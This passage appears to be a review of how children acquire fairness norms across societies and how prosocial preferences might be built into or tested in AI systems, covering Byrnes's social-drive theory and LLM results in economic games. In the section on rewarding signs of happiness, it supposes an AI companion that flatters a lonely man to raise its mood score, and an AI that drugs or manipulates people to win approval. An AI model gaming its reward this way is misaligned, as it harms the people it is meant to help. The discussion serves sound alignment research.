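*The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies* (Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues, 2015) studied envy and guilt separately in 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15. One child in each pair could accept a division of treats or reject it, leaving both with nothing. Some of the deciding children were offered 1 treat while the other child got 4, and the rest were offered the reverse. All of them were also offered equal divisions of 1 each. Children showed inequity aversion if they rejected unequal divisions more often than equal ones.

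In a study of seven countries, children in every country rejected allocations that gave them less than another child. This behavior appeared by age 4 to 6 in the US and Canada, and by about 10 in Mexico. Only children in the US, Canada and Uganda also rejected allocations that gave them more, and they started several years later. *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* (McAuliffe, Blake and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study of children aged 4 to 9, gives the usual ages as about 4 for rejecting getting less and about 8 for rejecting getting more.

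Fehr and Schmidt's formula can explain why a child rejects getting less than another child more easily than why a child rejects getting more. Accepting 1 treat while the other child gets 4 is worth 1 − 3α, so a child whose envy weight (α) is above one third should refuse. Accepting 4 while the other child gets 1 is worth 4 − 3β, so a child should refuse only if their guilt weight (β) is above 1.33, but Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β never exceeds 1. Even a child who chooses erratically would reject this division more often than an equal one only if β were above 1. Either some children feel more guilt than Fehr and Schmidt assumed, or they are following a norm or protecting their reputation with the child sitting opposite.

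Rejecting a disadvantage leaves the other child with nothing, so it isn't kind. Blake and colleagues suggest that it may be an early sense of fairness that applies only to oneself, or a way to stop a rival getting ahead. Other primates show some signs of objecting to a disadvantage, according to the review *The prefrontal cortex and (uniquely) human cooperation*, but it is unclear whether any object to being ahead. All this fits a disposition that needs little teaching, because resenting a disadvantage can protect a child's interests in any society.

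Giving up an advantage probably needs more cultural support. Blake and colleagues suggest that Western norms of equality may explain the result, and note that the Ugandan schools had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, so it needs to be tested in Ugandan communities whose schools have different amounts of Western contact. Children in the other four countries might also start to reject an advantage when they are adults.

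### When societies diverge

Adults differ widely in how much they share. In 2005, Henrich and colleagues reported results from ultimatum, dictator and public goods games in 15 small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and farmers. Pure self-interest did not predict behaviour in any of them. People tended to be more prosocial in societies where they traded more in markets and where daily life rewarded cooperation more. Individual differences within a society, such as wealth or age, explained much less. These results suggest that people bring the habits of their community to the games, but they can't show when people acquire those habits.

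In 2013, House and colleagues tested 326 children aged 3 to 14 from Los Angeles, Fiji and four foraging, herding or farming societies. Each child chose between (1, 1) and (2, 0), and between (1, 1) and (1, 0), where the first number is the child's own reward and the second is the reward placed opposite. The children made both choices with another child sitting opposite and with nobody there.

When another child was present, children chose to share 34% of the time, even though it left them with less. They chose the same option 22% of the time when the other seat was empty and the second treat went to nobody. Many apparently generous choices may therefore have been mistakes or a preference for equal piles. The Swiss experiment had no empty-seat condition, so it can't show how much of the sharing there had these causes.

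When sharing meant giving something up, children in all six societies shared less as they grew older, until middle childhood, which begins at about six. They then shared more, moving towards the level of adults in their own society by amounts that differed between societies. When children could share without giving anything up, they shared more with age in much the same way everywhere. Both results match the predictions about genes and culture, but they would also fit learning without any specially evolved capacity, because children everywhere have to find out what their neighbours expect.

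The children in that experiment could see their partners, so some may have hoped for repayment. A later study, *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development* (House, Kanngiesser and colleagues, 2019), used an absent, anonymous partner. The participants were 833 children aged 4 to 17 and 255 adults from eight societies. Among adults, 54% of Americans chose (1, 1) over (2, 0), compared with 20% of the Shuar of Ecuador and 20% of the Hadza.

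Adults shared more if they thought sharing was right, and also if other people in their society thought so, whatever their own view. Children's choices began to resemble those of local adults from about age 8, and the resemblance became statistically reliable after about age 10.

The researchers then tried to change children's behaviour. Before choosing, each child watched a video of a local adult thinking aloud about the options. The adult said either that sharing was right and keeping both rewards was wrong, the opposite, or, in a neutral version, that both options were fine. Compared with the neutral video, the generous message multiplied the odds of sharing by about 4.3, and the selfish message cut them by almost two thirds. A child with a 40% chance of sharing after the neutral video would have about a 74% chance after the generous one and about a 19% chance after the selfish one.

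These effects were similar in the six societies where the researchers showed all three videos. Children in different societies seem to learn norms in much the same way and to behave differently because the norms differ. Learning norms can also make children less generous, as when an adult praises keeping both rewards.

Newer studies find a similar pattern in other behaviour. Amir, Ahl and colleagues (2026) studied fairness, trustworthiness, forgiveness and honesty in 413 children aged 5 to 13 from five societies. Younger children tended to be self-interested and older ones followed local norms more closely, according to Boston College, where the team's laboratory is based.

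### Approval and punishment

Adults praise children who share and scold those who don't, and a child could learn to be generous simply because it earns approval. However, infants help whether or not they expect a reward, and material rewards can even reduce later helping. In a 2008 experiment by Warneken and Tomasello, 20-month-olds who received a toy for helping later helped less than those who had received praise or nothing.

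Approval probably matters more as children get older. *Children's inequality aversion in intergroup contexts* attributes part of the decline in selfish choices to a growing concern with looking fair to others. A child who shares only to look fair would probably stop when nobody can find out, but one who has come to feel guilty about keeping too much would probably continue. *The ontogeny of children's social emotions in response to (un)fairness* describes a theory in which children internalize their community's norms through guilt, shame and pride, and these feelings can outweigh self-interest.

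Children also enforce norms on each other, so a selfish child risks punishment from other children as well as from adults. In *Across six societies children engage in costly third-party punishment of unfair sharing*, McAuliffe, Bangayan and colleagues (2025) studied 535 children aged 5 to 15 from six countries and found that they punished selfish sharing between other children, sometimes giving up something of their own to do so.

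But children don't accept every norm about punishment equally. In *Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment* (2020), House, Kanngiesser and colleagues told some children that punishing selfishness was right and others that punishing generosity was good. In some societies, the message about selfishness had more effect. ASU News' *A universal human psychological response* (2020) reports that children there already seemed certain that punishing generosity was wrong.

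None of these experiments shows how much of a child's lasting generosity comes from years of praise and scolding. Measuring that would require varying how parents raise their children, which would be hard to justify. The 2019 video study does show that a child can change her behaviour after hearing what is right, without first receiving a reward or punishment for her own choice.

### Does generosity need self-control?

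Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012) found that people contributed more to a public good when they had to decide within ten seconds than when they had to wait. They argued that people are generous by intuition, since people who had to resist temptation to be generous should give less when they have no time to think. On this account, people learn cooperative habits that benefit them in daily life, apply them automatically in the laboratory, and become more selfish once they reflect.

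The effect did not replicate well. In 2017, Bouwmeester and colleagues combined 21 new runs of one of the original experiments. People under time pressure contributed 0.4 percentage points less than those who had to wait, practically no difference. In the original data, people under time pressure had contributed 8.6 points more.

The disagreement is partly about which participants to count. About two thirds of the people under time pressure in the replications missed the deadline. When the researchers excluded everyone who broke the time limits, as the original analysis had, the hurried group contributed 10.4 points more. But this leaves only people who decide quickly anyway in the hurried group, and if they are more generous to begin with, the group will look more generous even if hurrying has no effect. The comparison that includes everyone avoids this problem, so its result of almost zero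 deserves more weight. A stricter way of hurrying people might still have an effect.

The evidence on the role of self-control is also mixed. In 2006, Knoch and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt part of the right prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in control. Participants accepted more unfair offers in the ultimatum game, although they still judged the offers unfair. People may therefore need self-control to act on a sense of fairness when that means turning down money. But refusing an unfair offer isn't generous, so giving may not need self-control in the same way.

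Children's behaviour fits both views. In a study that House and colleagues describe, American children aged 3 and 4 said they should share equally but didn't do so until 7 or 8. They may have lacked self-control, or they may have known the norm before they cared about it. The infants who gave away fruit did so an average of 3.2 seconds after picking it up, or 1.6 seconds in the hungrier group. Giving so quickly looks intuitive, but many other infants ate the fruit.

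There may be no general answer to whether generosity is intuitive. If intuitions are partly learned habits, a person from a community where sharing is routine may give without thinking, while someone from elsewhere has to make an effort.

### Learning whom to be fair to

Children also learn to favour their own group. In Fehr and colleagues' study, 45% of 7- and 8-year-olds chose (1, 1) over (2, 0) when the partner came from their own school, but only 12% did when the partner came from another school. Sharing with outsiders didn't increase with age, so a child who seems to be getting fairer may be getting fairer only to her schoolmates.

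In *Developmental Differences in Prosocial Behavior Between Preschool and Late Elementary School*, Flook, Zahn-Waxler and Davidson (2019) saw a similar change in the US. They compared 46 preschoolers with 52 children aged about ten and found that the older children's sharing depended more on who the recipient was.

Fehr and colleagues connect this to a theory that altruism and favouritism evolved together through conflict between groups, because people who sacrificed for their own group helped it win. They suggest that culture also plays a part. The sharing experiment can't separate the two explanations, because children of 7 or 8 have had years to learn who belongs to their group. Under either explanation, favouritism seems to come from the same development that makes children fair.

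### Children compared with AI learners

Oliveira and colleagues liken their onion-sharing AI to a child who picks up her community's values by watching. The comparison is useful, but it is incomplete because children also hear what people approve of and learn how others react to them.

Children and AI systems also have different starting points. Infants help others before they could have learned much about norms, while IRL agents and feedback-trained models have no concern for others unless the data or the designers supply it. Children also have something to lose when they share, such as sweets they could have eaten themselves.

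| | Child | IRL agent | Feedback-trained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starts with | A disposition to help, and probably an early dislike of being behind | Inputs that designers chose and a reward function with no useful content yet | A base model's ability to predict text |
| Observes | What people do, what they approve of and how they treat her | Recordings of people's actions | Human writing, then example answers and scores based on raters' choices |
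| Is rewarded for | Getting what she wants, winning approval and perhaps seeing others do well | Whatever the inferred reward function scores highly | Answers that raters would probably prefer |
| Has at stake | Food, toys, friendships and reputation | Only points in its task | Nothing that it clearly values |

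## Building social drives into an AI's reward

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks people care about each other because their brains produce reward when other people feel good. In his view, an AI that only watched people would learn what kindness looks like without gaining a reason to be kind, so its designers would have to write a similar reward into it. He is describing a future AI that learns by reinforcement as the brain does, not today's language models.

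An agent that has felt pain might dislike the thought of its partner in pain just because it resembles the thought of its own pain. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that learners drop a desire once it stops predicting reward, so this sort of empathy would fade. Suppose the resemblance leads the agent to expect a reward of −4 when its partner is in pain, but the reward is always 0. If each episode corrects a fifth of the error, the agent expects only −0.43 after ten episodes. One reader of Byrnes's work replied that learning wouldn't discard associations that help to earn reward. This seems right about knowledge, but an agent can know that its partner is in pain, and use that fact, without minding the pain.

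### How a brain could detect somebody else's feelings

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and the amygdala, starts out random and builds up everything a person knows. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows rules that the genes specify. It produces inborn rewards and punishments, such as pleasure in eating when hungry, so it acts as a reward function.

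Genes can easily make pain unpleasant. They can't so easily make it unpleasant that Zoe is sad, because each brain stores that thought in its own pattern of activity, and nothing labels the pattern. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem. His solution works roughly like this:

1. Simple detectors in the brainstem respond to human faces, voices and ways of walking. They switch on a signal that means "thinking of a person".
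2. The learning subsystem learns which thoughts go with this signal. Those thoughts can later switch it on by themselves, so remembering Zoe works as well as seeing her.
3. The signal makes the brain ignore its own bodily feelings for a fraction of a second. Any feeling still active in its thoughts is then one that it associates with Zoe.
4. A predictor that has learned to recognise the brain's own pleasure and displeasure reads this feeling. Because the signal is on, the steering subsystem treats the feeling as Zoe's.

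The predictor doesn't learn during these moments, which prevents the fading described above.

Two more quantities turn Zoe's feeling into a reward. One is how far the brain classes her as a friend or an enemy, which sets the sign. The other is bodily arousal, which reflects how much is at stake. A woman may like her boss and her neighbour equally but react more strongly to her boss's moods. As a rough formula:

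reward = friendliness × importance × the other person's apparent pleasure

Suppose her friendliness towards both men is 0.8, and each man's happiness seems to be −5. If the neighbour's importance is 0.25 and the boss's is 0.75, she gets a reward of −1 from the neighbour's unhappiness and −3 from the boss's. Friendliness times importance acts like the altruistic weight w, except that it varies between people and applies to feelings instead of money.

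The theory can also account for reciprocity. Byrnes suggests that the brain shifts people towards "friend" when it associates them with good experiences and towards "enemy" when they make life worse. The effective w therefore changes with how the other person behaves, as in economists' formulas for reciprocity. But the theory's formula doesn't compare one person's outcome with another's, so a dislike of inequality would have to come from something else, perhaps learned norms.

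### Sympathy, approval and their failures

The same circuit can make people want others to like them. When Zoe looks a man in the eye, his detectors respond strongly, and at that moment she is also thinking about him. He is therefore especially likely to get a reward when she feels good about him in particular. Byrnes sorts the circuit's rewards into four kinds:

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about me |
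| --- | --- | --- |
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: I want her to be happy | Approval Reward: I want her to think well of me |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: I want her to suffer | Provocation Reward: I want to pick a fight with her |

Sympathy Reward explains why people help a friend in distress, and Byrnes thinks it also makes general principles about preventing suffering appealing. However, people can escape the discomfort of seeing someone suffer without helping, by looking away, persuading themselves that the sufferer is fine, or coming to see him as an enemy, unimportant or not really a person. They can also feel sympathy for things that don't need it, such as teddy bears. Sympathy gives people some motive to make others happy against their will, and a good actor can manipulate sympathetic people by pretending to be upset.

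Byrnes uses Approval Reward to explain why people seek credit, avoid blame and follow norms. In his account, people also imagine what others would think, so they can take pride in honesty when nobody is watching. Some even care how a cartoon character would judge them. But the same drive makes people chase status, and it makes cruelty rewarding to someone whose friends admire it.

A reader of *Social drives 2* (Byrnes, 2025) pointed out that wanting approval explains why people follow norms, but explains less well why they first began to punish others for breaking them. Punishing a liar earns approval only if people already take punishment as a sign of honesty. Byrnes replied that people could first get angry with each other for entirely selfish reasons. For example, Alice gets angry with her sister Beth because Alice wants pizza, Beth wants sushi, and their parents will buy only one. Everyone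 learns from such quarrels that people get angry about things they think are bad. Carol can then impress Doris, who loves honesty, by getting angry with a liar. This is plausible, though Byrnes says he hasn't worked out how Alice comes to see Beth as an enemy.

A reader of *Social drives 1* also objected that people can feel real compassion for a wounded enemy soldier while still wanting his side to lose. If an enemy's suffering were rewarding, the soldier's wounds should please them. In a different exchange, Byrnes suggested that people switch rapidly between seeing someone as a friend and as an enemy, depending on what they attend to. That could explain the compassion for the soldier, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any reaction to him would fit one view or the other.

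The theory may also assume more innate mechanisms than necessary. A reader of *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (Byrnes, 2022) argued that children could learn much of their fear of strangers from scratch by noticing that some things move in ways that simple physics doesn't predict.

Byrnes is confident about the two subsystems and the detectors but calls his specific social circuits speculative and "oversimplified at best". As far as he knows, no one has found the neurons that would separate friends from enemies. To find the "thinking of a person" signal, he proposes locating the brain's face detector and tracing its output. He also predicts that people with low arousal will tend to want admiration more than they feel compassion, but he hasn't checked this. The 2026 preprint of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* is still a sketch, and no one has tested the theory in a working AI.

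### What a developer would have to code

In 2026, Byrnes considered how to put Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward into an AI. The AI would need concepts that match human emotions, and the reward code would have to locate those concepts inside the trained network. He leans towards interpretability methods, which are used to work out what a network's internal activity represents. A detailed model of human emotions would help, but he says nobody has one.

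The AI would also have to apply these concepts when it thinks about people. This part looks easier, because ordinary machine learning can already detect faces and speech. The last piece of code would turn the emotions the AI attributes to people into reward.

Byrnes would probably leave out spite by keeping the AI's friendliness toward everyone positive. By the formula above, this would also remove negative reciprocity, so the AI would never refuse an insulting ultimatum offer out of anger. He doesn't think an AI needs spite to resist bullies, because it can do so out of sympathy for their victims. But he worries that an AI without spite might fail to recognise it in others, since the circuit uses one's own feelings to recognise other people's.

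He judges any plan by three constraints. Developers must know how to give an AI the intended motives. The AI must then help protect the world, within months, from a superintelligence that somebody else might build and lose control of. People must also be willing to carry out the plan. The second constraint depends on his belief that brain-like AI would lead to superintelligence very quickly, which many researchers doubt.

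His favourite plan is to build an AI that wants to find out the truth about these dangers and tell people, even when they don't want to hear it. He hopes that an AI with an inborn dislike of confusion would come to take pride in honesty, much as a wine lover may come to take pride in being a connoisseur. He thinks rewarding it only with people's approval would be worse, because an AI can learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest. He still says he hates the plan and expects it to fail, and prefers it only because the others look worse.

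He doesn't know how strong Sympathy Reward should be. If it is too strong, the AI may keep everyone on heroin, and if it is too weak, it will have no effect, though there should be a workable range in between. He also worries that people may be honest partly because they might get caught lying, whereas a superintelligence could lie without that risk. He thinks pride in one's own honesty can survive such an imbalance of power, but only if the designers set it up correctly.

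### Rewarding an agent for another's choices

An agent may be able to help people without detecting their feelings. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained helpers to give another agent, the leader, more options. They argue that having many options is useful for almost any goal, so a helper can usually help this way without knowing what the leader wants.

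In small grid worlds, they measured choice by the variety of positions the leader could reach within a certain number of steps. In larger games they used the unpredictability of its next move:

choice = −Σ P(a) × ln P(a)

Here P(a) is the probability that the leader makes move a. With five equally likely moves, choice is ln 5, or about 1.61. With only one possible move, it is 0.

| Task | How the helper could help | Result |
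| --- | --- | --- |
| Door | Stand on a switch that holds a door open | Helpers that looked far enough ahead opened the door |
| Dead end | Keep out of the leader's way | Some helpers that looked only a short way ahead blocked the leader |
| Picking apples | Stand on the other side of an apple, since picking it takes two | About as good as a helper trained on the leader's own reward |
| Tag | Shield the leader from three chasers | Chasers caught the leader less often than with helpers trained on its own reward |
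| Sharing out resources | Give each of two consumers what it likes | 7% to 8% of attempts to consume failed, compared with 8% for a helper trained on the consumers' rewards and 34% for a random one |

These are good results for helpers that received no information about what the others wanted. In the apple game, the leader's choice was also closely linked to its success. With a cooperative partner, the leader had 55% of the maximum choice and earned 94% of the maximum reward. With a partner that moved at random, the figures were 19% and 4%.

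Rewarding helpers for protecting the leader's options can fail in a dead end. The leader's apple lay at the end of a narrow corridor, where the leader would have few ways to move. Some helpers therefore blocked the entrance, which protected the leader's options but kept it from reaching the apple.

Measuring choice by unpredictability also means that a helper could earn more reward by keeping the leader undecided than by letting it carry out its plan. Suppose the leader knows exactly where it wants to go, so it makes one move with a probability of 96% and each of the other four with 1%. By this measure, it has only 14% of the maximum choice.

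Franzmeyer and colleagues trained new helpers for each task, so their results show that one reward formula works in several games, but not that a trained helper would go on helping in a game it had never seen. In the apple and tag games, they calculated the reward directly from the leader's policy, which a helper would normally have to estimate by watching. The helpers also had no interests of their own, apart from a small penalty for leaving the field in tag, so the results don't show how much a helper would give up for somebody else.

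### Sharing needs, feelings and representations

Other designs are closer to Sympathy Reward. One couples an agent's internal needs to its partner's. Suppose two agents each need 10 units of energy, and the first has this reward:

reward = −(10 − own energy)² − w × (10 − partner's energy)²

If the first agent has 10 units and its partner has 4, giving away g units gives the agent a penalty of g² and reduces the partner's shortfall to 6 − g. The best gift is 6w/(1 + w) units. The agent gives nothing when w is 0, 2 units when w is 0.5, and 3 units, an equal split, when w is 1.

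The squared terms lead the agent to give moderate amounts, and to give more to those in greater need, although its reward never compares the two agents directly. In a new task, the coupling would still encourage helping as long as the agent could read its partner's energy. It couldn't read a person's energy this way, so it would have to infer their needs, which is the problem Byrnes's circuit is meant to solve.

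In brain-inspired models of affective empathy, an agent tries to infer a partner's distress from its own experience. The agent learns which outward signs accompany its own distress. When a partner shows the same signs, the agent becomes distressed too, and it earns reward by relieving that distress. It should also help in a new task if distress looks the same there. But an agent that has learned to help partners who cry out may ignore one who suffers silently. The agent can also relieve its own distress, and so earn the reward, by turning away instead of helping.

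Self-other overlap training, a technique for language models, adds nothing to the reward for a task. Developers pair sentences that differ only in whom they are about, such as one about what the model will do and another about what Bob will do. They then train the model to reduce a penalty:

penalty = distance between its internal activity for "self" and for "other"

A model that represents other people much as it represents itself may be less inclined to deceive them. But a small distance between the two representations doesn't guarantee concern, since a model that cared about neither itself nor Bob could have no penalty at all. A useful helper also has to distinguish itself from Bob, because the right response to Bob's hunger is to feed Bob. In Byrnes's circuit, the "thinking of a person" signal makes this distinction by marking the feeling as somebody else's.

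The training also covers only the sentences that developers choose. To find out whether the training makes a model more generous, they would have to test it on tasks with unfamiliar wording where honesty or sharing leaves the model worse off.

### Producing the signs of happiness

An AI that is rewarded when people seem happy can raise its reward without making them better off. Suppose an AI companion scores a lonely man's mood out of 10 from his face and voice, and he starts at 4. Helping him arrange a visit to his sister would raise the score to 6 this evening, while flattering him would raise it to 9. The AI will flatter him every evening, even if he would be much happier a year from now with his sister's company.

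Designers could reward the AI's best estimate of how a person feels, or will feel, instead of the person's expression. Training someone to smile on command would then gain the AI nothing, because the smile wouldn't raise its estimate. This is an improvement, and it is closer to Byrnes's proposal, where a belief about someone's feelings can trigger the reward. But the AI would still gain by avoiding evidence that the person is unhappy, as people do when they look away from suffering. Even with an accurate estimate, it could earn a high reward by giving the person a drug that made them truly happy.

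Byrnes relies on Approval Reward to prevent this, since most people would be ashamed to drug a friend against his will. But approval also has outward signs, and an AI that wanted admiration could produce them by manipulating people or, in the extreme, by altering their brains. Byrnes answers that pride in being a certain kind of agent doesn't depend on anyone's reaction. He gives human examples of such pride but can't yet say how to produce it reliably in a machine.

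Choice-based rewards avoid this trap because a man in a drugged stupor has few options, but they can still be high when a man is miserable, since he may have plenty of options. Combining the happiness and choice rewards would be better than using either alone, but a large enough gain in happiness could still outweigh a loss of choice. The designers would have to decide how much choice a person must keep, however happy he would be without it.

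### Status and outsiders

Human social drives also produce snobbery, feuds and massacres, and Byrnes says designers shouldn't copy them slavishly. Removing spite would prevent an AI from enjoying an enemy's pain, but people also harm outsiders without hatred, because they pay outsiders little attention or consider them unimportant. In the formula, an outsider with an importance of 0.01 counts for almost nothing, however friendly the AI is.

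Designers could set friendliness and importance at the same level for everyone, which would prevent the kind of favouritism that Swiss children showed towards their schoolmates. The AI would then care as much about people who had cheated it as about those who had helped it, so the theory's explanation of reciprocity would no longer apply. That may be a good trade-off for a machine with great power over strangers. However, detectors for faces and voices would not respond to 10,000 flood victims who appear in a report only as a number. The AI would have to learn that the number stands for people, and its sympathy for them would depend on how well it had learned this.

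Status-seeking is harder to remove, because it comes from the same reward as norm-following. An AI that valued everybody's approval equally would have less reason to court the powerful, but it might tell each person what they wanted to hear, or side with a majority against an unpopular minority. Byrnes would still give the AI some desire for real people's approval, partly because he thinks it supports respect for democratic fairness.

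## What makes learned prosocial preferences hold or fail

An AI system's learned prosocial preference is useful only if it is robust, meaning that it still guides behaviour when conditions change. Researchers have tested robustness by changing the task, the wording, the stakes or the partner, or by training the model further.

An agent with an altruistic weight w of 0.4 and no other social motive cooperates in the standard prisoner's dilemma. The table shows what it should do after each change.

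| Change | Example | What the agent should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New task | It plays a dictator game in which the experimenter multiplies each pound it gives | Give if the multiplier is above 2.5 |
| New wording | The moves have different names | Keep cooperating |
| Higher stakes | Every payoff is 100 times as large | Keep cooperating |
| Selfish partner | The other player always defects | Keep cooperating |
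| Further training | Its developer trains it to write code | Keep cooperating |

Whether a change in behaviour is a failure depends on which preference the agent is supposed to have. For example, an agent that cared about reciprocity would stop cooperating with a selfish partner.

### New tasks

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) introduced MoralSim, a set of repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games. Each game comes in a plain version and three business stories. In one story, the model runs a company and decides each month whether to use data that violates people's privacy. In a month with 100 potential users, each of the two companies gets 50 if neither violates privacy. If only one does, it gets 75 and its rival gets 25. If both do, privacy watchdogs notice, and each company gets only 30. Violating privacy therefore gains a company 25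 users if its rival doesn't do the same and 5 if it does.

Nine models played against partners that always cooperated or always defected. Every model cooperated more in the stories than in the plain games, but none did so consistently. Averaged over the stories, the share of moral choices ranged from 7.9% for Qwen3-235B to 76.3% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o went from 20.1% in the plain games to 68.1% in the stories.

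Every model Backmann and colleagues tested behaved less morally in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game. They suggest this is because the prisoner's dilemma allows no partial contributions, and because its instructions may make defection seem legitimate by listing it as an option. The first explanation fits GPT-4o, whose public goods score fell markedly when the researchers counted only full contributions, but not DeepSeek-R1 or Llama 3.3, whose scores hardly changed.

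These scores measure whether a model follows a norm, not whether it is altruistic towards the other player. In the privacy story, a company that respects privacy when its rival does gets 25 fewer users than if it violated privacy, and the rival gets 25 more. An altruist who cared only about the two companies would therefore respect privacy only if her w were above 1. When the rival violates privacy, the same choice leaves the company with 5 fewer users and the rival with 45 more, so a w above one ninth is enough. An agent with a w of 0.4 would therefore respect privacy only when its rival violated it, unless the agent also cared about the users.

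A simpler test is whether a model adjusts when cooperation no longer requires any sacrifice. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested models in 20-round prisoner's dilemmas against scripted partners, then replaced the dilemma with a "harmony game", in which cooperating earns a player more whatever the partner does. Both a selfish agent and an altruist should cooperate every time in this game. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated only about 60% of the time, often because they tried to match their partner. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 always cooperated.

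Newer models can therefore tell these two games apart, but they don't all have the same preferences in them. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) used 38 games and found that models from different developers and generations still differ in how much they cooperate.

### New wording and assigned personas

Some wording changes make little difference. When Backmann and colleagues paraphrased the instructions for two of their games, the moral choices of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 changed by only 1.8 percentage points on average. But wording that changes what a choice seems to be about can have a very large effect.

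In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked 82 models to imagine a vote among all living people. Anyone who picks option A survives, while anyone who picks option B dies if fewer than half pick B. One version emphasised that A was safe and B could be fatal, and the other that everyone would survive if more than half picked B. Models picked B 4.3% of the time in the first version and 68.8% in the second. The rate rose from 0% to 100% for Mistral's models, but only from 25% to 35% for DeepSeek's.

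Wang and Zhang treat B as the cooperative choice, but everyone would also survive if everyone picked A. Picking B helps others only if enough of them also pick it, so an altruist should choose B only if she expects a close vote. The second version may have changed the models' predictions of how others would vote, rather than how much weight they gave those voters' lives.

Psychologists have a more direct way to measure that weight. Social value orientation (SVO) describes how a person trades off their own payoff against another's, from competitive to altruistic. In the usual test, the person makes six choices, each from nine ways to divide points, and the score is an angle:

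SVO = arctan((average given to the other − 50) / (average kept − 50))

Someone who always takes the most for herself, and is generous only when she loses nothing by it, scores about 8 degrees. An altruist with a w of 0.5 and someone who always picks the most equal division both score about 37, so the score can't distinguish altruism from inequity aversion.

In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) gave this test to eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5. The scores depended on how the test was presented. GPT-5.4 looked selfish when it chose for itself and prosocial when the prompt asked it to predict a person's choice. Listing the nine options in reverse order tended to lower the models' scores, even though the payoffs stayed the same.

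The scores also didn't predict how the models behaved in another task, the centipede game. Two players take turns with a pot that starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn. A player can take 75% of the pot, which ends the game and leaves the partner the rest, or pass and let the partner decide. If neither player takes the 75% within six turns, they both get nothing in one version of the game and split the pot equally in the other. People behaved differently in the two versions, but most of the models behaved almost the same in both.

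Saponara and colleagues then gave each model the six SVO choices of a real person, told it that these were its own choices, and asked it to act accordingly. They repeated this for 56 profiles and weighted the results by how common each profile was among people. The gap between how often models and people took the pot shrank by an average of 25% in the version that could end with nothing and 36% in the version that could end with an equal split. The largest reduction was about 70%. Models given more prosocial profiles generally passed more often, as more prosocial people do.

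This is an improvement, but in the version that could end with nothing, tossing a coin at every turn still matched people's behavior better than six of the eight models did. The prompt also gave the model its score and the type of person that score indicated, so the model may have acted on the label instead of inferring anything from the choices. The ability to play many types of person may be useful for simulating a population, but it is less reassuring in an assistant, because whoever writes the prompt can choose the assistant's preferences.

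Assigned personas don't fully determine how agents behave, though. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) ran 2,700 ultimatum games between agents told to be greedy, fair or selfless. Each pair had up to five rounds to divide $10. The agents nearly always picked a strategy that matched their role. For example, greedy proposers chose to open with a greedy offer in 896 of 899 games. But on average they ended up with 60% to 64% of the money, less than the 70% or more that the researchers expected from greedy people.

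Yadav and colleagues suspect that developers' training for cooperation makes the models play the greedy role more moderately. This is plausible, but the 70% figure was their estimate of a greedy person's opening demand, so it isn't surprising that players settled for less after bargaining. The greedy agents' opening demands were also further from the expected range than the fair agents' were, which is better evidence of moderation. To show that training caused the moderation, the researchers would have to compare these models with base models.

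### Higher stakes

In some MoralSim games, the simulation ended early if the model's payoff fell below a threshold. All nine models made fewer moral choices when this could happen. The more moral models also survived less often. GPT-4o-mini survived 52% of the rounds in which it was at risk, while Qwen3-235B, the least moral model, survived all of them.

Backmann and colleagues measured how much each condition helped predict a model's moral choices. The risk of elimination accounted for 14% of the total for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 2% for GPT-4o, so the same threat affects some models much more than others.

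An agent can change its behavior under a threat of elimination without changing its preferences. Suppose acting morally loses 25 users this month and also creates a 20% chance of elimination, which would lose another 500. The expected loss is then 25 + 0.2 × 500 = 125 users, five times the loss without the threat. Someone with a stable concern for others could reasonably accept a loss of 25 users but not 125. To show that a model's preferences had failed, researchers would need to find it giving up its principles to avoid a loss it would have accepted before.

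Raising the payoffs without adding a threat may have little effect. In Lu and colleagues' games, GPT-4o's choices hardly changed when each point was worth 10,000 times as much. This could mean that its preference is robust, or that imaginary money doesn't affect its choices.

### Selfish partners

In the games by de Melo and colleagues, the scripted partners were either generous or extortionate. Generous partners always rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection. Extortionate partners cooperated just enough to encourage the model to cooperate, but never let the model earn more than they did. The three newer models cooperated with generous partners 91.2% of the time and with extortionate ones 17.7% of the time. They also cooperated more when told in the instructions that the partner had a good reputation.

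This resembles reciprocity, but a selfish player would also cooperate with a generous partner to keep receiving rewards. The last round separates the two explanations, because the partner can no longer respond. With generous partners, GPT-5.2 always defected in the last round, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, and otherwise was more likely to cooperate if the partner's facial expressions seemed friendly. GPT-5.2's earlier cooperation therefore looks like a way to earn points. Claude's looks more like a preference for returning kindness, though it may just have repeated a move that had worked for 19 rounds.

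In MoralSim, the partner's behaviour was the best predictor of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's moral choices. DeepSeek-R1 defected in the prisoner's dilemma whatever its partner did. GPT-4o stayed relatively cooperative even with defectors, so it would be easier to exploit.

Models also seem to cooperate more with partners that are similar to them. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) found this by testing all 276 possible pairs of 23 models, including each model with itself. A developer who tests a model only against copies of itself may therefore overestimate how well it will cooperate with other companies' models.

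### Does deliberation make models selfish?

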